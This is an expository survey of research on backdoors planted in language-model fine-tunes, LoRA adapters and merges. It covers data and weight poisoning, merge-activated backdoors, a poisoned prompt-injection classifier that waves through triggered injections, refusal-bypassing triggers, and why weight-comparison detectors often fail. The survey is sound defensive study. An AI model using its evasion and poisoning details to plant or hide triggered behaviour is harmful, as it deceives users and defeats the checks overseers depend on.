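# Backdoors hidden in genuine fine-tunes, LoRA adapters and model merges, and whether weight comparison can find them

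## Fine-tunes, adapters, merges and the backdoors they can carry

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a word, phrase or topic chosen by an attacker. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its users expect. Research on backdoors began in 2017 with image classifiers and later moved to large language models, which people often share, making it easy for attackers to distribute backdoors. Most shared language models are modified copies of a few well-known ones. Anyone who downloads a copy can subtract the original's weights from the copy's to see what changed, but honest training also changes the weights, so a change alone doesn't indicate a backdoor.

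Suppose a developer wants to protect a language model application from prompt injection, which is text from outsiders containing instructions meant to hijack the model. On a public hub, the developer finds a classifier that labels incoming text as an injection or as benign. It scores well on the standard test set, so the developer puts it in front of the application, where it catches injections. But it misses injections that contain one particular phrase, which appears nowhere in the test set. Lelle (2026) built this case as an experiment in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* and needed only a couple of dozen doctored training examples. The classifier is meant to read text from strangers, so anyone who knows the phrase can get past it.

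*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical backdoor that makes a medical question-answering model recommend one drug company's brand whenever a certain symptom comes up. Several more recent papers study backdoors that make a chat model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

### Weight differences and LoRA adapters

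A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. A base model is the published model from which others start. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller dataset for a narrower purpose, such as classifying prompts or writing database queries. The weight difference, or delta, records what this did to the numbers:

weight difference = fine-tuned weights − base weights

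The subtraction is done entry by entry, so both models need the same architecture, and the result means little unless the base is the right one. The differences are usually small. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that they mostly stay within 0.002 when a model has learned from example answers, but can reach about 0.03 after continued pre-training, which is a heavier kind of training. Both kinds of training are legitimate, so a large difference is not suspicious in itself.

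The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, and the share of toxic text in its output rose from 4.8% to 57%. When they instead added random changes of the same magnitude to the weights, the share stayed at 4.8%. The effect depends on the direction in which the weights move, and there are as many independent directions as there are weights.

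Storing a full set of weights for every task is expensive. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the base model and trained two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix they wanted to change. If the base matrix W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the adapted matrix is

W + BA

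The product BA has the same shape as W, so it is a weight difference like any other. Its rank (the number of independent directions in it) is at most r, which the person training the adapter picks in advance. B starts at zero, so the weight difference does too. A constant, α/r, scales the product, and α and r are normally stored in a small configuration file beside the weights.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 1/128 of the full matrix. Liu and colleagues put a LoRA adapter for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, at about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model itself, and people share such adapters freely.

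An adapter file already holds the weight difference as two factors, B and A, so comparing weights requires no subtraction. The factors are not unique, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product BA unchanged. Two files can therefore look different and do exactly the same thing. Comparing the products avoids this problem. A publisher can also add BA to the base model and release the sum as if it were an ordinary fine-tune. Subtracting the base then recovers BA, apart from rounding.

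### Merging

Weight differences can be added together, and model merging exploits this. Ilharco and colleagues gave the name task vector to the weight difference of a whole fine-tuned model. To merge several fine-tunes of the same base, one scales each task vector by a merging coefficient and adds the results to the base:

merged model = base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Each τ is a task vector and each λ is its coefficient. Ilharco and colleagues used a single coefficient for the whole sum in most of their experiments and chose it using held-out data. The version with one coefficient per task is more general, and *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) uses that version in its theory.

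In tests on eight image-classification tasks, models merged from two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two fine-tuned models behind them, and the best model merged from all eight kept 91.2%. Merging needs no further training and none of the original training data, which makes it attractive for combining other people's models. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues tried to improve their own text classifiers by adding task vectors from 427 compatible models they had found on the Hugging Face hub.

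Later methods process the task vectors before or during the addition, mainly to stop the ingredients from interfering with each other. TIES, introduced in *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), sets the small entries of each task vector to zero, picks for every weight the sign with the larger total magnitude across the ingredients, and averages only the entries with that sign. DARE (Yu and colleagues) sets a random share p of the entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p), which leaves the expected value of each entry unchanged.

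### Measuring a backdoor

An attacker usually creates a backdoor with poisoned examples, which are training examples that pair the trigger with the output the attacker wants. In the classifier case, a poisoned example is an injection with the trigger phrase attached and the label "benign". The rest of the training set teaches the carrier task, which is the job the model is advertised for and really performs.

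Two numbers then describe the result. Clean accuracy is performance on the carrier task without the trigger, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoor behaviour. The two can have different denominators. For example, Lelle computes clean accuracy over all 116 prompts in a test set and attack success over the 60 that are injections. A clean classifier also misses some injections, so the attack success rate should be compared with a clean model's miss rate.

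Studies also define success rate differently, so 90% under one definition is not comparable with 90% under another. For a chat model with a backdoor that bypasses its refusals, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, count the harmful prompts containing the trigger that get the answer the attacker wants. Liu and colleagues count the answers that mention a planted brand name in one experiment, and in another they use a language model to rate how positive the answers are.

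### Three routes for an attacker

The most direct way to plant a backdoor is to add poisoned examples to a real dataset for a real task, train a model or adapter on the mix and upload it. Alternatively, the attacker can plant the examples in a dataset and wait for someone else to train on it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, call this second method data poisoning and use weight poisoning for the case where the attacker releases the model. The distinction matters to users who rely on a publisher's reputation, because under data poisoning an honest publisher unknowingly releases the backdoored model.

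An attacker can also alter an adapter that someone else has published and republish it, perhaps under a new name. Chen and colleagues assume that this attacker has the adapter's weights, its configuration and the public description of its task, but not the data used to train it. The attacker wants a file with the same architecture as the original and nearly the same behaviour except when the trigger is present. Chen and colleagues also track the false trigger rate, which is how often the backdoor fires when it should not, because a backdoor that fires in ordinary use is easy to notice. Unlike an adapter trained from scratch, an altered copy has a clean original that may still be online. A defender who found the original could subtract it from the copy to isolate the attacker's changes, but it may be hard to find because the copy need not mention its source.

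The last route is merging, where the attacker contributes one ingredient and the victim merges it with others. *BadMerging* (2024) showed that a single backdoored ingredient can compromise the whole merged model, even though the attacker does not know how the victim will merge. This is difficult because the merging coefficient scales everything in the ingredient, including the part that produces the backdoor. At a coefficient of 0.4, which Yadav and colleagues recommend for plain addition when there is no data for tuning, that part is reduced to 40% of its original strength and mixed with the task vectors of models the attacker has never seen. A backdoor that still works after merging is called a merge-surviving backdoor.

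*Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a merge-activated backdoor. Before merging, the trigger does nothing, and the model refuses harmful requests with or without it. Merging adds the other models' task vectors, which move the weights a little further, far enough for the trigger to work. This is a problem for platforms that inspect uploads one at a time, because a test for the behaviour would correctly find nothing in the uploaded file.

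### What each side knows

In Lelle's account of the classifier case, the attacker controls the training data and procedure, writes the description on the hub, and can test the adapter on anything before publishing it. The attacker could therefore train several adapters and upload only the best-behaved one. The attacker cannot change the software in which the victim runs the adapter, or alter the base model, whose files users can check against a published hash (a short fingerprint computed from their contents). Once the adapter file is public, the defender can study it for as long as they like.

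The defender has the base weights, the downloaded file and the task that the publisher claims for it. Papers differ considerably on what else the defender may use. Lelle lets the defender run the adapter on any input, and optionally compare it with a trusted clean adapter for the same task. Huo and colleagues allow a little task data and a set of generic harmful prompts. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, allow only the adapter's weights, arguing that a hub has too many files to run each one. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, also allow only the weights, and do not assume that the defender knows the task. However, both of these teams first train their detectors on large collections of adapters that they know to be clean or poisoned, so their defenders rely on more than the weights of the adapter being checked.

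No defender in these papers has the training data or knows the trigger. Without the trigger, testing behaviour means searching through an enormous number of possible phrases. The defender also lacks a clean twin, which is the file the same training run would have produced without the poisoned examples, with everything else unchanged, including the random seed. Subtracting a clean twin from the suspect file would leave only the effect of the poison, making the problem close to trivial. The trusted reference adapter that Lelle allows is much less useful. Someone else trained it, probably on other data and with another seed, so it also differs from the suspect for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

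### Why a genuine task gives cover

*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) writes a poisoned task vector as a sum:

poisoned weight difference = clean task part + backdoor part

A defender who compares weights sees only the total change. That total can be split into parts in infinitely many ways, and nothing in the file shows where one part ends.

In a bare edit, by contrast, someone changes a few weights directly to alter one specific behaviour, without training the model on a task. Researchers have developed such methods to correct facts, such as the name of a head of government. ROME, a widely used method, makes a rank-one change to edit a single fact. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, showed that for a related method that edits many facts at once, the rank of the weight difference equals the number of edited facts. The directions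 in the difference also point to the subjects of those facts. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the team recovered more than 99% of the edited subjects, although they needed to know the editing method and have a list of candidates that included the right ones.

Recovering an edit may not even require the base weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the inserted answer from the edited matrix alone, and the predictions were correct at least 88% of the time on each of the four models they tested. These edits changed facts rather than adding triggers, but an edit that used the same mathematics to tie a trigger to an output would presumably leave the same kind of trace.

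A LoRA adapter's rank gives no such count, because the publisher normally chooses it (16, for example) whether or not there is a backdoor. The genuine task also occupies the same directions that the backdoor uses. Sun and colleagues in effect tested this kind of cover on a small scale when they mixed decoys into the edit as a defence against their own method, which made the real subjects much harder to recover. The genuine task in an adapter probably does the same on a larger scale, without extra work by the attacker.

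The task also provides an innocent explanation for changes to the weights. Any difference is suspicious in a file presented as an exact copy of the base model, but a file presented as a prompt-injection classifier has to differ, and nobody can say in advance by how much or where. Yu and colleagues found that deleting 90% of the entries in the weight difference at random often leaves performance nearly intact. A vast number of different changes can therefore do the same job about equally well, so there is no single correct version to check the file against. Good accuracy on clean inputs is enough to pass the one test most users will run, and Liu and colleagues point out that it also helps the file spread, because people download adapters that work.

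Even so, the backdoor part is still in the sum. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues start from the idea that a backdoor is usually much simpler to learn than a real task, since it is just a fixed response to a fixed cue. If so, training may concentrate it in one or two strong directions, which would then account for more of the total weight difference than the strongest directions do in a clean one.

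## What it means for a poisoned weight difference to look ordinary

A strong direction in a weight difference indicates a backdoor only if clean fine-tunes rarely have one as strong, and a defender can't tell that from a single file. Training involves chance, so running the same recipe twice produces two different weight differences, and publishers use many recipes. The clean weight differences a defender might encounter therefore form a probability distribution, and the poisoned ones form another. Detection means deciding which distribution a given weight difference came from, which statisticians call hypothesis testing.

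In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) model backdoor detection with a fair coin flip that determines whether an attacker gets to replace some of the training examples. Standard training turns the dataset into weights, and the detector has to work out from those weights, plus some extra clean examples, whether the attacker got to do so. It can flag a clean model (a false positive) or pass a poisoned one (a miss). Both error rates matter, because a detector that flags every model never misses a poisoned one. Yet Pichler and colleagues observe that researchers have tested almost all defences only on backdoored models, without giving a false positive rate.

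### The best possible test

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. To see what it has to do with detection, let S be the set of weight differences that a detector flags. Its false positive rate is the probability that a clean weight difference lands in S, and its miss rate is the probability that a poisoned one lands outside S. Adding them gives

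false positive rate + miss rate = 1 − [P(S | poisoned) − P(S | clean)]

By definition, a test's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate cannot exceed the total variation distance between the poisoned and clean distributions, so its two error rates always sum to at least 1 minus that distance. Canonne (2024) proves this in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* and shows that a test reaches the limit if it flags exactly those outcomes that are more probable under the poisoned distribution than under the clean one.

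Suppose a defender reduces each weight difference to a single score, and the scores of clean and poisoned files follow bell curves of equal width, with the poisoned curve centered one standard deviation higher. The best threshold is halfway between the peaks. About 31% of clean scores fall above it and 31% of poisoned scores fall below it. These error rates sum to 0.62, and the total variation distance is one minus that sum, or 0.38. If clean and poisoned files were equally common, the detector would be right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the gap between the peaks is small, the distance is roughly 0.40 times the gap in standard deviations, according to *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017), so a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation gives a distance of about 0.04.

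Most detector papers give an AUC, the chance that a random poisoned file scores above a random clean one. For bell curves this follows from the gap. The difference between the two scores is itself bell-shaped, with mean d and standard deviation √2, where d is the gap in standard deviations. The chance that it is positive is

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A gap of one standard deviation gives an AUC of 0.76.

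The AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but anyone scanning a hub is interested only in the strict ones. With 100,000 clean files, a false positive rate of 1% already means 1,000 false alarms. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) therefore treats the whole curve, the lowest achievable miss rate at every false positive rate, as the complete measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart. For two bell curves, *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) gives it as

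lowest miss rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − d)

where α is the false positive rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. These formulas give the following values:

| Gap d | Total variation distance | Lowest sum of errors | AUC | Misses at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 5% |

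A detector with an AUC of 0.98 can still miss a quarter of the backdoors at a 1% false positive rate. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the table is only a guide.

### Why size is a weak signal

The simplest score is the size of the weight difference, usually its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the weight difference is the sum of a task part and a backdoor part, then

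total² = task² + backdoor² + 2 × task × backdoor × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the parts. Let the task part have length 1 and the backdoor part length 0.1. If they are at right angles, the last term disappears and the total is √1.01, or about 1.005. A backdoor a tenth as large as the task raises the norm by only 0.5%. Right angles are a reasonable default, because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If the backdoor points slightly against the task, with a cosine of −0.05, the norm does not change at all.

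Whether a defender can detect a 0.5% rise in norm depends on how much clean norms vary. If their standard deviation is 5%, the rise is a tenth of a standard deviation and the AUC is 0.53, which is close to guessing. If their standard deviation is only 0.1%, the same rise is five standard deviations and the AUC is above 0.999.

Two sets of experiments fit this picture, suggesting that size can distinguish poisoned files when the clean ones are nearly alike in every other way. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested how well the norm alone separates clean from poisoned adapters on three base models and got average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61, the weakest result among the five kinds of statistic they tried. By the formula above, that is a gap of only 0.25 to 0.4 standard deviations. Their clean adapters came from eight datasets, including school mathematics, programming and sentiment classification,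 so the norms could vary for many reasons other than poisoning. Lelle trained clean and poisoned adapters for one task with the same settings, and the average norm separated the two groups perfectly at each rank tested, although the groups at ranks 8 and 32 were very small.

The norm also does not measure direction, which varies widely among clean fine-tunes. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) compared task vectors from image models fine-tuned for the same task. The average cosine between two of them was only about 0.55, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two vectors of length 1 with that cosine are √(2 − 2 × 0.55) ≈ 0.949 apart. Subtracting someone else's clean fine-tune from a suspect one would therefore leave a remainder nearly as long as the task vector. A backdoor of length 0.1, at right angles to that remainder, would lengthen it only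 from 0.949 to 0.954.

Pawlak and colleagues also subtracted clean fine-tunes from backdoored ones for the same task and found that the result was not concentrated in unusually few weights. On a sparsity scale from 0 to 1, the differences scored about 0.32 to 0.33, the same as ordinary task vectors. Language models may behave differently.

The backdoor is hard to find largely because the defender does not know its direction. In the example with a cosine of 0.55, the part of each clean vector that the others do not share has length √0.45, or 0.67. If that part were spread evenly over a million directions, only about 0.0007 would fall along any one of them. A backdoor of length 0.1 along a single direction would be about 150 times larger, and a defender who knew the direction could easily detect it. The true contrast is probably smaller, because training favours some directions over others.

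### What makes clean weight differences vary

The size of an ordinary weight difference depends most obviously on the task and the data. Teaching a model to answer with one of two words may change the weights little, while continued pre-training moves them much further. A higher learning rate or a longer run also tends to move them further. A higher LoRA rank lets training change the weights in more directions, and the scaling constant α/r changes with the rank. The base model fixes the number and shape of the matrices, so a norm measured on one base model may be meaningless on another.

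The random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the matrix A in a LoRA adapter. Because the matrix B starts at zero, the first changes to the weights can only use input directions that A already contains. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds therefore begin by changing the weights in different directions. On one 7-billion-parameter model, Lelle found that the seed affected the weight statistics more than the number of poisoned examples did.

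A defender who knows some of these conditions can compare the suspect with clean files made under the same ones. Statisticians call this conditioning, and it helps because of how variance adds up:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages

Comparing scores only within the same task removes the variation between tasks. Suppose a backdoor raises a score by 3 points, clean scores within one task have a standard deviation of 1, and the task averages have a standard deviation of 4. With all tasks pooled, the standard deviation is √(1 + 16) = 4.1, so the backdoor shifts the score by 0.73 standard deviations and the AUC is about 0.70. Within a single task, the same backdoor shifts the score by 3 standard deviations and the AUC is 0.98.

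In Lelle's experiments, a threshold set on rank-16 adapters caught none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. Setting a separate threshold for each rank solved the problem, which is easy for the defender to do because the configuration file states the rank.

The defender can verify the base model but usually has to trust the publisher's description of the task and the training recipe, if the publisher describes the recipe at all. An attacker could claim an unusually aggressive recipe to explain a large weight difference. It seems safer to condition on what the defender can establish from the file and to allow for variation in everything else.

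Conditioning also requires many clean examples. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated on 400 clean adapters for each base model, or 50 per dataset. If a defender sets the threshold at the highest of 50 clean scores, the next clean adapter of the same kind has a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) of exceeding it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 100 clean adapters for every combination of task, rank and base model.

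### What a summary can lose

Ignoring the rank discards information, and so does replacing millions of weights with one norm. The data processing inequality covers all such losses. Canonne explains that applying the same function to outcomes from two distributions can reduce the total variation distance between the distributions but cannot increase it.

The norm is computed from the weights, so if it separates clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, the full weights must too. The reverse does not hold. If all clean weight differences pointed one way and all poisoned ones pointed the opposite way, with equal lengths, their norms would be identical even though their directions would distinguish them perfectly.

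The theorem also applies to behaviour, because a model's output on a given input depends on its weights. Running a suspect model on test prompts cannot reveal anything that was not already in the weights, but it may make the information far easier to extract. Summaries help in a similar way, because a detector with a few hundred example adapters can learn a rule for twenty numbers much more reliably than one for twenty million.

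### What "undetectable" can mean

In a paper, "stealthy" or "undetectable" may mean only that one detector missed the backdoor. To show this, researchers need to test the detector on enough clean and poisoned files to estimate its false positive and false negative rates, and the result applies only to that detector under those conditions. The statistic that worked best for Lelle on a Qwen model had an AUC of only 0.56 on a small Llama model, where several closely related statistics reached 1.000. The Llama results come from only six adapters, so a statistic unrelated to poisoning would have at least a one in twenty chance of ranking every poisoned adapter above every clean one.

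Pichler and colleagues constructed an example in which a detector projected two-dimensional training data onto one fixed direction and checked whether the result looked clean. An attacker who knew the direction altered about half of the 150 samples without changing the distribution of the projected data. The detector missed the attack, even though the altered data changed the trained classifier's decisions. At right angles to the chosen direction, the altered samples lay about seven standard deviations from the clean ones, so a different projection would have exposed them.

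They also proved a much broader result about detectors that know the distribution of clean data exactly but don't know the attack. If the data can take infinitely many values, then for any such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than chance. With finitely many values, detection is possible in principle but can require an impractical amount of data. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it would take at least 10^3697 training examples at an error rate of 10%.

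The theorem proves that every detector has some attack that beats it, but not that any single attack beats every detector. Detection is therefore not hopeless, since a detector built with a particular attack in mind might catch it easily. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific settings, and conclude that designers should state what they assume about the attacker.

A stronger claim is that a whole family of statistics fails, such as everything one can compute from the norms of an adapter's matrices. On the 7-billion-parameter model, none of Lelle's norm-based statistics exceeded an AUC of 0.70 on its own, but that doesn't show that the whole family fails, because combining weak statistics can produce a strong one. If k independent statistics each have a gap of d, the best combination has a gap of d√k. Twenty such statistics, each with a gap of 0.5 and an AUC of 0.64,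 would together reach a gap of 2.2 and an AUC of 0.94. Real statistics overlap, so the gain is usually smaller, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues separated all their test adapters by combining twenty features, most of which were far from perfect alone.

To show that a family of statistics fails, researchers would also have to test combinations of them, with enough adapters to fit those combinations properly. Better still, they could show that the numbers the statistics are computed from have the same joint distribution in clean and poisoned files. By the data processing inequality, no function of those numbers could then distinguish clean files from poisoned ones.

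The strongest claim is that no test can succeed, which means that the total variation distance between the full distributions is close to zero. No number of failed detectors can establish this, because a detector's error rates give only a lower bound on the distance. If they sum to 0.3, the distance is at least 0.7, but if they sum to 1, the bound is zero. Measuring the distance directly is also infeasible. Canonne shows that learning an unknown distribution takes a number of samples proportional to the number of possible outcomes, and that certifying two distributions as close typically takes far more samples than telling identical ones from distant ones. Even if each of the 131,072 numbers in a rank-16 adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix could take only two values, there would be 2^131,072 possible outcomes.

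Mathematical proofs that a backdoor is undetectable so far cover only special constructions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), for example, covers networks with a frozen random first layer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) rules out only tests that run in a reasonable time.

For an ordinary poisoned adapter, the strongest claim is probably false. When the trigger was attached to injections, Lelle's prompt-injection classifier let through 1.7% of them with a clean adapter and all of them with a poisoned one. That rate depends only on the weights, so for a known trigger the clean and poisoned distributions hardly overlap.

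A secret trigger makes the overlap larger, because the poisoned distribution then includes adapters for every phrase the attacker might have chosen. For the overlap to be complete, clean models would already have to react just as dramatically to some phrases. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give a toy example of this in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, where every function outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who can also choose the original function can tamper with it by picking a new exceptional input at random. The result looks like any other function of the same kind, so no detector can do better than 50%. Their defender has to judge a single input as it arrives rather than the whole model, but the same symmetry would also defeat weight comparison.

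Clean language models also fail on some inputs, but a short phrase that makes a good classifier let every attack through is presumably much rarer than an ordinary failure. If so, the weights contain evidence of the backdoor, and the defender has to find it with limited computing power and a limited supply of clean files for comparison.

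## Experiments on adapters trained with a few poisoned examples

In a controlled experiment, researchers plant the backdoor themselves, so they know the trigger and exactly how many poisoned examples they used. Liu and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind at the start of 2024, on adapters that were also trained for useful tasks. They trained one Llama-2-7B adapter for coding on about 20,000 examples and another for solving maths problems on about 800. They made two poisoned versions of each. One mentioned an unrelated brand whenever a question concerned a certain company, and the other gave negative answers about a certain politician.

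Poisoned data amounting to 1% or 2% of the task data was enough to plant the backdoors. The planted brand appeared in 85% of the coding adapter's triggered answers and 92.5% of the maths adapter's, and never with the clean adapters. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive), the sentiment of answers about the politician dropped from 73 to 30 with the coding adapter and from 76 to 32 with the maths adapter. All the reported brand rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of about 40 questions, so the gap between 85% and 92.5% may be only three answers.

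The genuine tasks barely suffered:

| | Coding benchmark | Maths benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.4% | 27.7% |
| Clean adapter | 19.8% | 30.2% |
| Adapter with the brand backdoor | 19.4% | 29.9% |
| Adapter with the negative-answer backdoor | 22.0% | 29.3% |

Every poisoned adapter beat the base model, and one beat its clean counterpart. But even the clean adapters improved on the base model by only about two and a half points, so it is hard to tell from these scores whether a backdoor would damage a skill the adapter had learned more thoroughly.

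The team later rewrote the paper with new models, tasks and backdoors, and made merging its main subject. The new version, *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), still included adapters trained on a mixture of task data and poisoned data, this time for Llama-3.1-8B. The backdoors worked more than 99% of the time. Scores hardly changed on commonsense questions (87.4%, against 87.5% for clean adapters) and medical exam questions (64.9% against 65.0%), but the coding score fell from 43.7% to 16.9%, so a poisoned adapter can evidently fail at the task it is meant to perform. The team ran each combination of settings only once, but the coding figure is an average over several backdoors and adapter layouts, so a single unlucky run probably doesn't explain the drop.

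### How many examples it takes

The 2024 experiment poisoned roughly the same share of the training examples for both tasks, one or two percent. That was 200 to 400 examples for the coding adapter but only 8 to 16 for the maths adapter, whose backdoor worked at least as well.

Lelle varied the number of poisoned examples used to train the prompt-injection classifier. The classification task had 546 genuine training examples, and the main base model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The trigger was a citation of a numbered section in an internet standard. In a first round, with one adapter at each setting, the attack almost never succeeded with up to 10 poisoned examples and always succeeded with 25. Lelle then trained 30 more adapters, using three random seeds for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24, and repeated part of the experiment on the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model.

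| Poisoned examples | Attack success, 1.5B model | Attack success, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0%* | 6% |
| 5 | 0%* | 26% |
| 7 | – | 66% |
| 10 | 2%* | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100%* |
| 23 | 92% | – |
| 25 | 100%* | 100%* |
| 50 | 100%* | 100%* |

*One adapter. The other figures are averages over three seeds.

On the small model, 25 poisoned examples made up about 4.4% of the mixed training set. Training went through the data five or six times, so the model processed poisoned examples roughly 140 times in total. This repetition affects comparisons with studies that go through the data only once.

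Clean accuracy stayed around 95% throughout. It was 94.8% with 50 poisoned examples and 95.7% for the clean adapter in the same round, a difference of one prompt out of 116. A test this small could easily miss a real loss of a point or two, but users probably wouldn't notice it either.

In the middle of the range, results varied widely between random seeds. At 22 poisoned examples, the standard deviation across seeds was 22 percentage points, and the average was lower than at 21. On the 7B model, five poisoned examples produced attack success of 3%, 15% and 58% with three different seeds. Lelle attributes this spread to which injections were chosen for poisoning, but the same seed also controlled the other random choices in training, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

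Attack success was also lower at the lowest rank. With 25 poisoned examples on the 1.5B model, three rank-8 adapters reached only 52% to 55% attack success, while all three rank-32 adapters reached 100%, as did the rank-16 adapter in the table. Clean accuracy was about the same at every rank. The attacker picks the rank and could presumably make up for a low one with more poisoned examples, so this result is a weak argument for low-rank adapters. The comparison also may not isolate the effect of rank, because Lelle kept α at 16 and changed only the rank r, so the scaling constant α/r fell from 2 to 0.5 as r rose from 8 to 32.

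The 7B model needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5B model and was slightly better at the genuine task. But this compares only two models, and size is not the only factor. On Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from another family, 25 poisoned examples gave an average attack success of 71% across three adapters, though one adapter stayed below about 30%. Clean accuracy on that model fell from 98% to about 95% or 96%.

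### Number or share

Lelle never changed the amount of genuine data, so those results can't show whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. Attack success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. They fitted this formula to the results:

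attack success = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

In this formula, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000, so the required share falls from 3% to 0.034%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their data about as well, which makes the exact numbers less reliable than the finding that the required number of poisoned examples grows very slowly.

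The extra clean data in this experiment consisted of harmless instructions, which had little to do with the backdoor and so may not have competed with it. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when it met the trigger. Every clean example was a question with an English answer, the behaviour the backdoor had to override. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were still enough for 80% success at each dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000, which makes it less likely that the first result depended on using unrelated clean data.

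The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only for a given way of training. In the same German-language experiment, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut it from 90 to 20. The order of the data also matters. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's training, enough clean training afterwards reduced attack success to nearly zero. An attacker who uploads a finished adapter has this problem only if the user trains it further.

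*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a similar pattern across earlier fine-tuning studies, where small numbers of poisoned examples, often less than 1% of the data, largely determined whether the attacks succeeded.

For larger models, the best evidence comes from pretraining. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Applying this result to today's largest models is an extrapolation, because 13 billion weights is small by current standards and gibberish is a crude behaviour. Still, neither these experiments nor Lelle's suggest that larger models need more poisoned data.

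This probably makes weight comparison harder. Adding genuine data may increase the task's part of the weight difference while leaving the backdoor's part about the same. If so, an attacker could hide a backdoor better just by adding more genuine data. This is a guess, because Souly and colleagues measured behaviour and not weights.

### What the adapter learns to recognise

An adapter trained with one trigger phrase may respond to a broader pattern. Lelle expected it to learn the structure of the phrase, so that any technical authority followed by a section number would set off the backdoor. To check, Lelle placed 42 phrases in front of the test injections and measured how often each one got the injection labelled as benign.

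The expectation was wrong. On the 1.5B Qwen model with 50 poisoned examples, the results were:

| Phrase in front of the injection | Attack success |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
| Another internet standard (RFC), with a section number | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 90% |
| Another body's standard, with a section number | 17% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare words | 3% |

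Removing the section number made little difference, but replacing "RFC" with the name of another standard nearly disabled the backdoor. The adapter had attached the backdoor to a token, a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit. It may not have been a single token, because lower-case spellings of the trigger also worked, and a model may well split those into different tokens.

Other RFC citations also set off the backdoor more often as it grew stronger. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations worked 26% of the time. With 25 examples, the rates rose to 100% and 92%.

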